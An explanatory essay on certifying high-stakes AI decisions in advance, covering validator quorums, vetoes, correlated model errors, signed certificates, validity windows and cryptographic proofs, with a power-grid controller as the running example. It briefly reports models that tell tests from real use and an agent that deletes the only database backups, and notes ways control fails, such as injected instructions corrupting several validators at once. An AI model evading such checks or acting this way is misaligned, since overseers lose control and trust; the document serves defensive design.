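# Certifying high-stakes AI decisions in advance: validity windows, human review and stale certificates

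## Why fast decisions cannot each wait for agreement

Pre-certification means checking and approving an automated system's actions before the system needs them. The result is a certificate, a signed record that certain actions passed the check and are permitted under stated conditions until a stated time. When the system needs to take one of these actions, it very quickly confirms that the certificate still applies, then acts without repeating the check.

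The method is meant for AI systems that must make decisions within milliseconds and whose mistakes would be grave. Their operators would like several independent checkers, or a person, to approve each decision, but neither can finish in time. Mobile networks already run at this pace. The "near real time" control loops that steer their radio equipment take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026, *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*). An AI controller in such a network might choose which antenna takes over a moving phone, or which class of traffic gets priority.

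A running example, with invented figures, is a power-grid controller that decides every 100 milliseconds whether to disconnect some customers, up to a total of 20 megawatts (MW), to stop a disturbance from spreading. Disconnecting them is safe only while a neighbouring line carries less than 100 MW. The controller cannot wait for agreement on each decision, because a vote of several AI models takes 400 milliseconds, in which four decisions come due, and a human review takes three minutes, in which 1,800 come due.

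### Why not trust one fast model

Letting a single fast model decide alone would avoid the wait for agreement, but such a model can act wrongly when the question changes. Kourtis and Xilouris tested models built for quick decisions, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. One of them, Laya, answers in about 33 milliseconds according to its developers, well within the grid controller's limit. But when the researchers changed the question, the version of Laya they had trained for the task still returned its old training answer in 98 to 99.5% of cases, and it acted wrongly in up to 80% of cases despite its confidence filter. Two rival systems that did take account of the question acted wrongly in at most about 14% of cases, but one was 11 to 29 times slower and ran on its vendor's servers, and the other depended on a much larger language model.

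Slower and more capable models have a related weakness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they solve some very hard problems and fail at some that look easy. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean test record weaker evidence of what a model will do once it controls something.

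The value of a second opinion depends on the task, but one measurement comes close to the case here. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a test in which AI checkers reviewed 500 proposed changes to computer infrastructure, some safe and some unsafe. A single checker approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel of different models with different specialities, some with a veto, approved 0.3%. He and Yu designed the panel themselves and excluded ambiguous cases from the count. In one of their examples of this kind of error, an agent that must free disk space finds a folder of backups marked "active", takes the word to mean that the backups are still being prepared, and deletes the only copies from which the database could be recovered. A conventional access control would allow the deletion because the command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it.

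Picking the best model in advance does not solve this either. *Not Self-Decidable* (October 2026) tested four models on a narrower judgement, whether a fixed procedure can check a given rule at all, and found that the safest model changes with the subject. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, looked cautious on one collection of rules, but on another it wrongly called rules checkable more often than the other three did. Requiring all four models to agree before accepting a rule as checkable kept this dangerous error at 1 to 3%, whichever of them was biased.

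### Consensus and the 3f+1 rule

Consensus is a procedure by which several checkers reach one verdict even though some of them may be faulty. A validator is a checker whose verdict counts, and may be a model, a program or a person. The quorum is the number or combination of validators that must approve before anyone issues a certificate.

The theory is more than forty years old and grew out of work on computers that must keep working when some of their parts fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates it with a story about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all attack or all retreat, but a traitor may tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine when the faulty part may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to other parts.

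A group needs at least 3f+1 members to tolerate f members that are faulty in this arbitrary way, so tolerating one faulty member requires at least four in total. This result surprised people when Pease and colleagues published it in 1980, because engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough.

The proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) uses a simple case with two sound validators, A and B, and a faulty one, C. C tells A that it approves and tells B that it rejects. When A and B compare what they heard, B tells A that C rejected. Either C gave them different verdicts or B is misreporting, and A cannot tell which. B has the same problem. Adding a fourth validator, D, which is also sound, solves this. In the first round, every validator states a verdict, and in the second, each passes on what the others said. A, B and D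 then hold the same three reports of what C said, so taking the majority gives them the same entry for C, whatever C did.

A second difficulty is that some members may not reply. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) considers a network in which messages can be delayed with no known limit. If up to f of a group's n members may be faulty, the group must be able to act on n − f replies, because the faulty members may never answer. But the missing members may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies received could be false. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the f false ones, which requires n to be greater than 3f. With one faulty member, a group of four can act on three replies, at least two of them honest, while a group of three would have to act on two, one of which could be false.

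Digital signatures help with the first difficulty but not the second. Pease and colleagues showed that sound members can reach agreement however many members are faulty, provided nobody can alter a message when passing it on. Their setting assumed that messages arrive without appreciable delay. Castro and Liskov also used signatures, but they still needed 3f+1 members because their network allowed unpredictable delays.

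A simple majority vote needs fewer members, provided that a trusted party counts it. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the figure as 2f+1 members to tolerate f faults, so three members for one fault. Fewer are needed because a faulty validator that reports to a single trusted counter gets only one vote and cannot send conflicting votes to different members. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies 2f+1 to language models for a different reason, that a model's mistakes are errors and not attacks. That reason seems weaker, because with a trusted counter even a malicious validator casts only one vote. The main danger from an attacker is that hidden instructions in a document that all the validators read could corrupt several at once, so that more than f are faulty.

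The number of voters needed depends on who issues the certificate. If one protected server collects the votes and signs, 2f+1 is enough. If controllers in several substations must agree without a server they all trust, 3f+1 are needed. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the 3f+1 rule to AI with four modules, three of which must agree before the system acts.

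Neither formula ensures that the agreed action is a good one. Classical consensus protocols keep copies of a system identical, and He and Yu point out that if the command is to delete the backups, the protocols will delete them on every copy. The validators have to judge the action itself, and both formulas assume that no more than f of them judge it wrongly. But models that share training data or come from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. If three validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe actions, which is He and Yu's figure, and erred independently, a bare majority of them would approve 9%. If their errors always coincided, the majority would approve 18.5%, so the two extra validators would add delay without reducing errors.

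Language models may also be unable to run such a procedure by talking to each other. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of fairly small models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) tried to agree on a number in which none had a stake. A single disruptive member was enough to make consensus collapse, and larger groups were slower and agreed less often even when every member was honest. It is probably safer to let ordinary software run the protocol and have the models supply only the verdicts.

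### Where the time goes

Exchanging messages causes part of the delay. Pease and colleagues' procedure takes f+1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faults, which is the minimum for any procedure according to the textbook chapter *Consensus*. Tolerating one fault therefore takes two rounds. On ordinary computers, these messages add little delay. Castro and Liskov built a file service on their protocol, which passes each request through three phases of messages, and it ran only 3% slower than a standard file service without copies.

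AI validators spend most of their time working out their verdicts. Kourtis and Xilouris found that, on the hardware they tested, of the kind a network operator would place near its antennas, a language model with eight billion parameters could not complete even one free-text answer within a second. Agreement takes longer still when validators revise their views after reading each other's reasoning, because they must answer again in every round. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models work through mathematics and general-knowledge questions together, and the models needed between 2.0 and 4.1 rounds on average to converge. Stopping after the first round risks accepting a wrong answer. In one of their examples, two of three models first answer 17, which is wrong, and after the models exchange reasoning, two of the three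 give the correct answer, 13.

Waiting for every model to answer also means waiting for the slowest. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, the slowest model in a round took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. The slowest model varied between rounds, so leaving one model out would not have solved the problem. On school-level arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 came last in half the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%. Their protocol stops as soon as enough members agree, which cut the average delay by a factor of between 1.2 and 20. Even so, the 400 milliseconds in the grid example is optimistic. He and Yu's panels took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, and the agents in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) took about 221 seconds.

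Faster chips will shorten all of these times but will not remove the underlying trade-off. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) states it as a theorem: as delays grow, a system cannot keep its deadlines without giving up some agreement about the state of the world. Which to give up depends on the case. Self-driving cars at a crossing should wait until all of them agree on whose turn it is, because a delay is better than a crash. A brake pedal should work at once, without waiting for the camera system to confirm what is on the road. The grid controller is a harder case, because the disturbance may spread if it waits, and it may overload the neighbouring line if it acts without agreement.

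Starting a new vote every 100 milliseconds, so that the votes overlap, would produce verdicts at the right rate. But a verdict that is ready within 100 milliseconds of an event must come from a vote that began at least 300 milliseconds before the event, and it concerns the grid as it stood then. A controller that acts on it is already relying on an earlier check and needs a rule for how old that check may be.

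### Slow checking first, a fast test at use

Because fast decisions cannot each wait for agreement, validators examine a set of actions in advance and, if the quorum approves, an issuer signs a certificate. Just before the action, a simple program compares a few facts with the certificate's terms. If no valid certificate exists, the system uses a fallback, a simple behaviour that its operators justified beforehand.

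*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system with this structure for cloud computing. An AI agent may propose changes but has no credentials to make them. A component called the airlock collects the evidence and approvals, then signs a certificate for one described action under one version of the rules. The certificate has a validity window, the period in which anyone may rely on it. A second component, the broker, holds the credentials. Before acting, it verifies the certificate and checks for changes since the approval. This certificate covers a single action that has already been proposed, whereas the grid controller needs permission for decisions that have not come up yet.

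Its certificate will last 24 seconds, a limit set by how quickly the load on the neighbouring line can drift. The 24 seconds start at the observation that supports the certificate, not at the signature. Similarly, in *TRW* (2026) an authorisation runs from the last exact observation, and once it expires the system must check again, hold or escalate. In 24 seconds 240 decisions come due, and the 400-millisecond vote takes only a sixtieth of that time. But the three-minute human review takes more than seven times as long as the certificate lasts, so a person cannot approve these certificates one by one and has to approve something that lasts longer.

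The weakness of this arrangement is that conditions can change between check and use. Suppose the flow on the neighbouring line was well below 100 MW when the validators checked it, but ten seconds later a generator elsewhere fails and pushes the flow above that limit. The certificate's signature is genuine and its validity window has fourteen seconds left, but disconnecting customers is now unsafe. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". To guard against it, the broker described by He and Yu aborts a firewall change if somebody has altered the firewall since the approval. A fast test at the moment of action narrows the gap to the age of the latest measurement, but only for the facts the test covers.

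The idea has several sources. He and Yu draw on runtime assurance, assurance cases, access control and consensus protocols. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an advanced controller and switches to a simple one when necessary. Assurance cases are structured safety arguments tied to evidence. Computers that vote on outputs also have a long record. The Space Shuttle, which deVadoss and Artzt cite as a precedent, flew with four computers that could outvote any one of them whose output disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer in reserve.

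### Certifying a decision, a model or a company

The word "certified" has three meanings in discussions of AI. Only the first, which concerns a decision, applies to the grid certificate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney transplants, defines this meaning precisely. The decision about a donated kidney is certified if the same action is best across the whole range of uncertainty in a model's estimate. If the best action changes within that range, the case goes to review. If the true value lies outside the range, the certified action may be wrong.

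Certifying a model means judging a particular version of a system across everything it may do. This also takes time, so the grid controller's problem recurs over a longer timescale. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a system that switches to a new version of itself and keeps running acts for a while under a version that nobody has certified yet. The alternative is to halt the system until the new version has been judged.

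A company's certificate would cover its procedures. The closest equivalent Bengio and colleagues describe is the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such commitments remain voluntary.

None of the three can substitute for another. He and Yu assume that the agent making a proposal may be faulty or compromised, but their system can still certify the proposal because approval rests on the evidence and the validators. Conversely, a careful company running a thoroughly tested model may still get an unsafe proposal, such as disconnecting 20 MW while the neighbouring line is carrying 110 MW.

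## How a certificate is issued before it is needed

He and Yu trace one request through their Sovereign Assurance Boundary, the cloud-computing system in which an airlock signs certificates and a broker acts on them. An AI agent that looks after a company's servers finds that a service is responding slowly. It proposes a new firewall rule to let in traffic on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. The request must pass a series of checks before the system carries it out.

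A compiler first turns the proposal into a typed contract, a form with fixed fields. The fields list the firewall group, the port, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to undo it, in this case by deleting the rule. Software can reject a contract with a missing or malformed field, and every validator judges the same request instead of its own reading of the agent's prose.

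A collector then gathers the evidence: the response-time measurements, the current firewall settings and the incident ticket. It computes a digest of this evidence, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one figure. The system also scores how much damage the change could do, which helps determine the checks the request must pass. The firewall rule scores 8.5, high enough to require a panel of validators as well as human signatures. Each validator works in isolation and signs its vote together with the contract and the digest, so nobody can attach the vote to another request.

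Before signing, the airlock confirms that policy allows this kind of action, that the evidence is fresh and comes from a trusted source, and that every required check has finished. It also verifies the broker's identity, the validity window and the revocation state. If the agent had asked to open port 22, which is used for remote logins, to the whole internet, the security validator would have vetoed the request and the airlock would not have signed anything.

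The grid controller's request could go through the same steps before any disturbance begins. Its contract might specify the circuits, the 20 MW total and the 100 MW limit on the neighbouring line. Its evidence would be recent, timestamped measurements of that line.

### Scoring the possible damage

The consequence score is a weighted sum of five estimates:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the "blast radius", or how many resources and services the action affects. P is the extra privilege the action needs, D is the sensitivity of the data it touches, I is how hard the action is to undo, and U is the uncertainty left by missing or doubtful evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which security engineers set by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. When there is little evidence, they tend to choose a stricter rating.

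The score, the organisation's policy and any legal restrictions together place the request on one of six levels.

| Level | Example | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| L0, advisory | Diagnostic query | The agent may only read |
| L1, manual draft | Restarting a batch of servers | The agent drafts the request and an operator submits it |
| L2, bounded autonomous | Restarting one service that stores no data | An automatic check against fixed rules |
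| L3, governed autonomous | Adding servers, or undoing a software release | A validator quorum and recorded evidence |
| L4, high-stakes autonomous | Firewall change or log export | A validator quorum, human signatures and revocation checks |
| L5, prohibited | Deleting audit logs | The system always refuses |

A weighted sum can hide a single severe danger behind several mild ones. Suppose each estimate runs from 0 to 1, each weight is 0.2, and an agent wants to delete the only backup of a small database. Irreversibility is 1, but blast radius and privilege are only 0.1 and the other two are 0, so the score is 0.24 out of a possible 1. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, their paper on the validator panel, He and Yu use a different formula that avoids this:

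R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ is the largest of B × P, γI and λD

With γ set to 1, the same deletion gets the maximum score of 1. Uncertainty can only raise the score. For example, a base score R₀ of 0.3 rises to 0.65 if ηU is 0.5. This formula seems better for a system whose mistakes are serious, though it will send more requests to slow and expensive checks.

Neither formula can correct a bad estimate. If nobody has recorded that a hospital depends on a circuit, the blast radius comes out too low and the request may get a weaker check than it needs.

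### What the certificate contains

The signed certificate has twelve fields, and most of them guard against a particular way of misusing an approval.

| Field | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Contract | The broker carries out a different action from the one the validators judged |
| Evidence digest | Someone edits the evidence after the vote, or reuses the approval in other circumstances |
| Consequence score | A dangerous action passes as a minor one and auditors cannot find out why |
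| Autonomy level | The agent gets more freedom than the risk allows |
| Checking path | A request skips a check that its level requires |
| Validators' signed votes | Someone invents or alters an approval |
| Human signatures, where required | A general "yes" counts as approval of a change the person never saw |
| Execution identity | Some other program uses the certificate |
| Validity window | An old approval stays usable indefinitely |
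| Policy version | An approval outlives the rules that justified it |
| Revocation number | A withdrawn certificate still works |
| Airlock's signature | Someone forges a certificate or changes one of its fields |

These fields take up 3.4 kilobytes on average. They can be used later to establish exactly what the validators approved and on what grounds, but they don't guarantee that the grounds are true. If a hacked but authorised sensor signs a false reading, the digest will preserve that false reading. Anyone who steals the airlock's signing key can issue certificates that pass every signature check.

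The list leaves out the action's result because the certificate is issued before the action is taken. The broker signs a separate record of the result, and a ledger links that record to the certificate.

### Choosing validators that fail differently

Semantic Quorum Assurance, by He and Yu, supplies the panel. It keeps a register of validators, each with a model family, a role and a set of data it may read. The six roles in their test were security auditor, server operator, database administrator, compliance reviewer, cost and reliability reviewer, and backup reviewer.

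For each request, a program ranks the eligible validators by their standing in the subject, how much variety they would add to the panel and whether they fill a required role. It adds them one at a time, skipping any whose past errors coincide too often with those of a validator already chosen. The riskier the request, the less overlap the program accepts. If two validators use the same model family and nobody has measured how often they fail together, the program assumes they may always do so. In the test, panels had two, four or seven members depending on the risk. If the program cannot assemble a suitable panel, it rejects the request or passes it to a higher authority.

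A deterministic program selects the validators. The gate that executes the change reruns the program and compares the result with the names on the votes, which stops a corrupted coordinator from choosing validators that are likely to agree.

Each approval counts as the validator's weight multiplied by a confidence figure, which the system derives largely from the validator's record rather than the model's self-reported confidence. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and three validators of weight 1 approve with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their total of 2.6 would be enough. But if the fourth validator is a security auditor with a veto and rejects the request with confidence above the veto threshold, the request fails regardless of the total.

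He and Yu removed these features one at a time to see which mattered. The full system approved 0.3% of unsafe requests. It approved 3.7% without the veto, 6.9% without the diversity rules, and 14.8% when every validator had the same general instructions instead of a role. A panel drawn entirely from one model family approved 21%, no better than a single checker, which approved 18.5%. The veto also made the system reject slightly more safe requests, 3.1% compared with 2.6% without it.

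### Majorities and vetoes

The 2025 proposal by deVadoss and Artzt to apply Byzantine fault tolerance to AI also calls for dissimilar modules, preferably from different vendors and with different training data. All the modules receive the same input, and one of them, the leader, proposes an output. The others compare the proposals they received and commit to one once enough of them report the same one. If the modules don't reach agreement, another one becomes the leader. Comparing proposals before committing prevents a faulty leader from getting the sound modules to act on different outputs.

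In this design the modules vote on each decision as it arises, so the action must wait for the vote. Semantic Quorum Assurance also delays a change while evaluating it, but the signed result can serve as a certificate if the request is made early enough.

The designs also treat a lone objection differently. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. They present this as a success because the fifth module is wrong, but the car would also drive on if that module were right. Under He and Yu's rules, a module that specialises in detecting people could hold a veto, and the car would brake. However, one faulty veto holder can block everything. This matters less for a certificate issued in advance than for a moving car, because after a mistaken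 refusal there is time to request the certificate again, and the controller still has its fallback.

deVadoss and Artzt recognise the problem. They note that requiring several modules to agree reduces false alarms but can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. They suggest adjusting the threshold to the action, with unanimity for the most sensitive ones. Their paper contains no experiment.

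*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) later reported that groups of language-model agents often withstood more faulty members than the classical limit of just under one third. On school-level mathematics, most arrangements still reached consensus when six of seven members were malicious, probably because an honest agent can solve the problem and reject a wrong answer, however many others repeat it. The agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, which a single disruptive member defeated, had no right answer to check against. The 3f+1 rule covers the worst that a faulty member could do, so good results on mathematics are a poor reason to relax it.

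### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose each of three validators wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests, and their errors are independent. A two-of-three majority wrongly approves an unsafe request if exactly two validators err (probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or all three do (probability 0.05³). The total is 0.7%, about a seventh of the rate for one validator.

Now suppose that all three also fail together in 2% of cases, perhaps because they learned the same error or received the same false measurement. The majority is then wrong in all of those cases and in 0.7% of the others, or about 2.7% of cases overall. Part of the increase occurs because each validator now errs 6.9% of the time instead of 5%. But even if each validator's total error rate stays at 5%, the majority is wrong 2.3% of the time.

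A larger panel hardly helps. Seven independent validators, each wrong 5% of the time, would produce a wrong majority in only 0.02% of cases. The shared failures raise this to slightly over 2%, and adding more validators of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error real models share. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err on the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

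effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of validators and r is their average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

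Some of those errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Newer models have replaced most of those Kohli tested, so the exact correlation has probably changed.

Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. The most similar pair in Kohli's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies, and a panel with one model per developer was worth only 1.9 votes. The evidence is mixed, however. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed every individual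 judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, although nobody could have identified that member without the answers.

These results seem to conflict with the steep fall in unsafe approvals that He and Yu report. One difference is that Kohli's models all received the same instructions and decided by simple majority, while He and Yu's had separate roles and some held vetoes. Another is that He and Yu wrote both the roles and the test scenarios. For example, one kind of unsafe request deletes the only usable backup, and one of the validators is a backup reviewer. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller for dangers that no role anticipates. When He and Yu made the validators' errors more correlated in simulation, unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 8.4% with fully shared ones.

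A more promising remedy is to mix different kinds of checker. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an earlier design with seven evaluators in five classes: two that apply written policy, two that examine what depends on the resource, one that assesses risk, one that simulates the effect and one that refers the matter to a person. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three classes. For the grid, a program that calculates the flow on each line could join the language models on the panel. It would not share their misreadings of text, but they could still all be wrong if they took their figures from the same faulty meter.

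### What the prototype test measured

He and Yu tested a prototype of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary on a single workstation. They prepared 500 contracts: 200 for changes to cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for data operations such as exporting logs. Three systems and security engineers independently labelled each contract with the correct decision and checking path. He and Yu ran the whole set five times, for 2,500 attempts. The panel had three validators and needed two approvals, and the security validator could veto. Stand-in programs simulated the cloud services, so no real system changed.

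A request that needed only a check against fixed rules took a median of 1.84 milliseconds. When the validator panel had to vote, the median was 185 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took more than 380. The broker verified a finished certificate in a median of 0.15 milliseconds. The grid controller's 100-millisecond interval therefore left ample time to verify a certificate, but not enough for the panel to vote.

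The 185-millisecond figure seems too low for a panel of large language models. In He and Yu's test of Semantic Quorum Assurance, the panels took seconds. Their earlier design, whose evaluators ran as small cloud functions, had a median of 52.6 milliseconds, so the time depends heavily on the type of validator. Even the fastest of these systems would be too unreliable for a vote on every grid decision, because one decision in twenty took longer than 112 milliseconds.

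The prototype had an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%, and it chose the same checking path as the engineers in 96.8% of cases. Both figures rest on few examples, because the five runs repeated the same 500 contracts. If the 0.4% refers to all attempts, it means about two contracts in each run, and the true rate for similar contracts could plausibly be between 0.05% and 1.4%. About 16 of the 500 contracts were put on the wrong path. The 96.8% figure does not distinguish paths that were too strict, which waste time, from paths that were too lax, which may let a dangerous request avoid the panel.

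A simulation cannot show how the system behaves when a distant network delays or loses messages. The test used recorded or invented data, so it could not show how misleading readings from a real sensor might affect the validators. A simulated firewall has no real software behind it, such as a forgotten payroll program, that could stop working when the rule changes. The engineers could label only the dangers they recognised. The results apply even less to the grid controller, because neither the prototype test nor the test of Semantic Quorum Assurance included physical infrastructure.

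### Votes and mathematical proofs

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates that prove an action obeys a policy, if the policy can be stated in formal logic. A validator's signature proves only that the validator approved the action.

The method translates the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "x equals 3" becomes (x − 3)², which is zero only if x is 3. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. Suppose a rule permits only action number 3, "disconnect", and only on circuit 7 or circuit 9. With a for the action and c for the circuit, the rule becomes

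(a − 3)² + (c − 7)² × (c − 9)²

The rule permits disconnecting circuit 9, which gives 0, and forbids disconnecting circuit 8, which gives 1. Cryptographic software can then produce a short proof that the result is zero, which the receiving system can check without trusting the agent or repeating its work. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data and the identity of the policy. Gabbay sets out the mathematics but has not yet measured how long such proofs take to produce.

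A certificate for a simple rule can be quick to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit of 10 million dollars without revealing the amount. Making the proof takes 6.2 milliseconds and checking it takes 1.0 millisecond on one ordinary virtual processor. The system behaved as intended in eleven experiments, including attempts to alter a proof or reuse it for another request. To prevent reuse, each proof contains a one-time number from the gateway that checks it, so an agent can prepare proofs in advance only if the gateway hands out these numbers early.

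Such a proof covers the figure the agent entered, which may be wrong. If a meter shows 90 MW while the line is carrying 110 MW, the proof that the flow is below 100 MW will be valid, but the action will still be unsafe. Gopalakrishna partly addresses this by using a protected area of the processor to authenticate the program that read the figure, though the tests so far used a mock version of the service that would certify this. Gabbay points out that a proof also does not show that the policy is wise or that the software translated it correctly.

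Many rules are also hard to express as arithmetic. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, which requires judgement. If a language model made that judgement, proving that it ran correctly would not be enough, because a model can run correctly and still reach a bad conclusion. The proof is also slow to produce. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

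*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a proof of concept that ties an agent, its request, the circumstances and the policy together in one proof. The paper distinguishes this evidence of permission from evidence of what the system later did, which needs a separate record.

Proofs and votes can work together, since the Sovereign Assurance Boundary accepts formal proofs as part of the evidence. The grid controller would often not need a proof that the flow is below 100 MW, because if it can see the measurement, it can compare the two numbers in far less than a millisecond. A proof becomes useful if the neighbouring line belongs to another company that will not disclose its flows, or if the safety calculation is too long for the controller to repeat. The validators still have to judge whether the measurements are believable.

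## How one certificate can cover many decisions

A certificate for a single firewall change saves no votes, because the validators still vote once for each action. The grid controller must make a decision every 100 milliseconds, so each of its certificates has to cover many decisions. An issuer can do this by permitting any action within stated limits, by approving several steps of a plan together, or by approving the rule that a model uses to choose its actions. A wider scope saves more votes, but the validators have to rule out harm in more situations that have not happened yet.

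| Scope | What validators must verify beforehand | Decisions covered by one approval | What the untrusted model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact action | That action, in the conditions expected when it is used | One | Which action to request |
| A set of actions within limits | Every permitted combination, or the worst one | All that fall due before the certificate expires | Whether to act, when, and which permitted action to take |
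| A stretch of a plan | Each step in order, and the state it leads to | As many steps as pass the checks | The content of the plan |
| A whole decision rule over a region of states | The rule's action in every state of the region, and that the system stays there | All, until the rule or the system changes | Every action, but the model itself must not change |

A model is "untrusted" in this sense if the safety argument works without assuming that its output is any good.

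### From one action to a set of actions

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the narrowest scope. Its "execution grant" covers one action with every detail specified, such as the amount and recipient of a bank transfer, and can be used only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) attaches a fixed number of uses to one approval. A durable record counts them, so an agent approved for three restarts of a server cannot get three more by opening a new session. But each use repeats the same action, so three uses of "disconnect circuit 7" would not let the grid controller disconnect circuit 9.

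*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) covers a set of actions instead. A user sets a ceiling on what an agent may do, and a monitor admits any action that stays under it. An admitted action has only the effects that its required permissions allow, the agent currently holds those permissions, and the ceiling allows every permission the agent currently holds. No effect can therefore exceed the ceiling, whatever the agent chooses. This holds only if every action passes through the monitor, the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, and the list of required permissions covers all of the action's effects.

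If the grid certificate covers ten circuits, the controller can disconnect them in 1,023 different combinations, too many for the validators to vote on one at a time. In a real network, the strain on the neighbouring line depends on where the disconnected circuits are as well as on their total load, so a program would have to search for the worst combination. If the strain depended only on the total and rose with it, the validators would only need to check the largest total, 20 MW.

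### Votes saved and when to renew

Suppose the controller's sensors take their measurements at 0 seconds. The vote takes 400 milliseconds, so the issuer signs the certificate at 0.4 seconds, and it expires at 24 seconds. The certificate serves every decision from 0.4 to 23.9 seconds, which makes 236 decisions for one vote. In general:

decisions per vote = (W − L) / d

One certificate can cover (W − L) / d decisions, where W is the validity window, L is the time from observation to issue, and d is the interval between decisions. Here that is (24 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 236 decisions.

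The next certificate must be ready by 24 seconds, so its measurements and vote must start by 23.6 seconds. Its window also starts at 23.6 seconds and ends at 47.6, so the following renewal must start by 47.2. The controller therefore needs one vote every 23.6 seconds, or about 153 votes an hour to cover 36,000 decisions.

That schedule leaves no time for delays. If a vote that starts at 23.6 seconds takes one second instead of 0.4, the controller has no valid certificate from 24.0 to 24.6 seconds, and six decisions go to its fallback. Starting at 20 seconds would allow for a four-second vote and still serve 200 decisions per vote. But the slowest of He and Yu's validator panels had a median of 4.12 seconds, so more than half of its votes would still finish after the old certificate had expired. Starting at 12 seconds leaves time for a slow vote or a second attempt, and one vote still serves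 120 decisions. Renewing early makes sense because extra votes are a small burden compared with a gap.

### Approving several steps of a plan

Fixed limits work less well when each action changes what the next one may safely be. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, propose Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance, which approves as much of the beginning of a plan as passes two tests. They adapted it from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small language model drafts several words and a larger one checks them together. The scheme works as follows:

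1. An untrusted model drafts the next K actions.
2. A trusted verifier simulates them in order. At the first action that would break a hard constraint, it discards that action and everything after it.
3. A value test finds the longest remaining run of steps that does not cost too much.
4. The system carries out those steps and asks for a new draft. If not even the first step passes, a trusted solver, which is a conventional optimisation program, chooses one action, and the verifier checks that too.

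The value test accepts the first k steps if

g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ|V̂(s)|

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state after the k steps, and g is the cost of those steps. V̂ is an estimate of what the solver would spend to finish the task from a given state, and τ is the tolerance. Suppose finishing from the current state would cost an estimated $100 and τ is 4%, so the ceiling is $104. The verifier has already removed the fourth drafted step because it would overcharge a battery. The first two steps cost $10 and leave an estimated $92 to pay, a total of $102, which passes. Adding the third raises the cost to $16 and leaves an estimated $90 to pay, a total of $106, which fails, so the system carries out only the first two.

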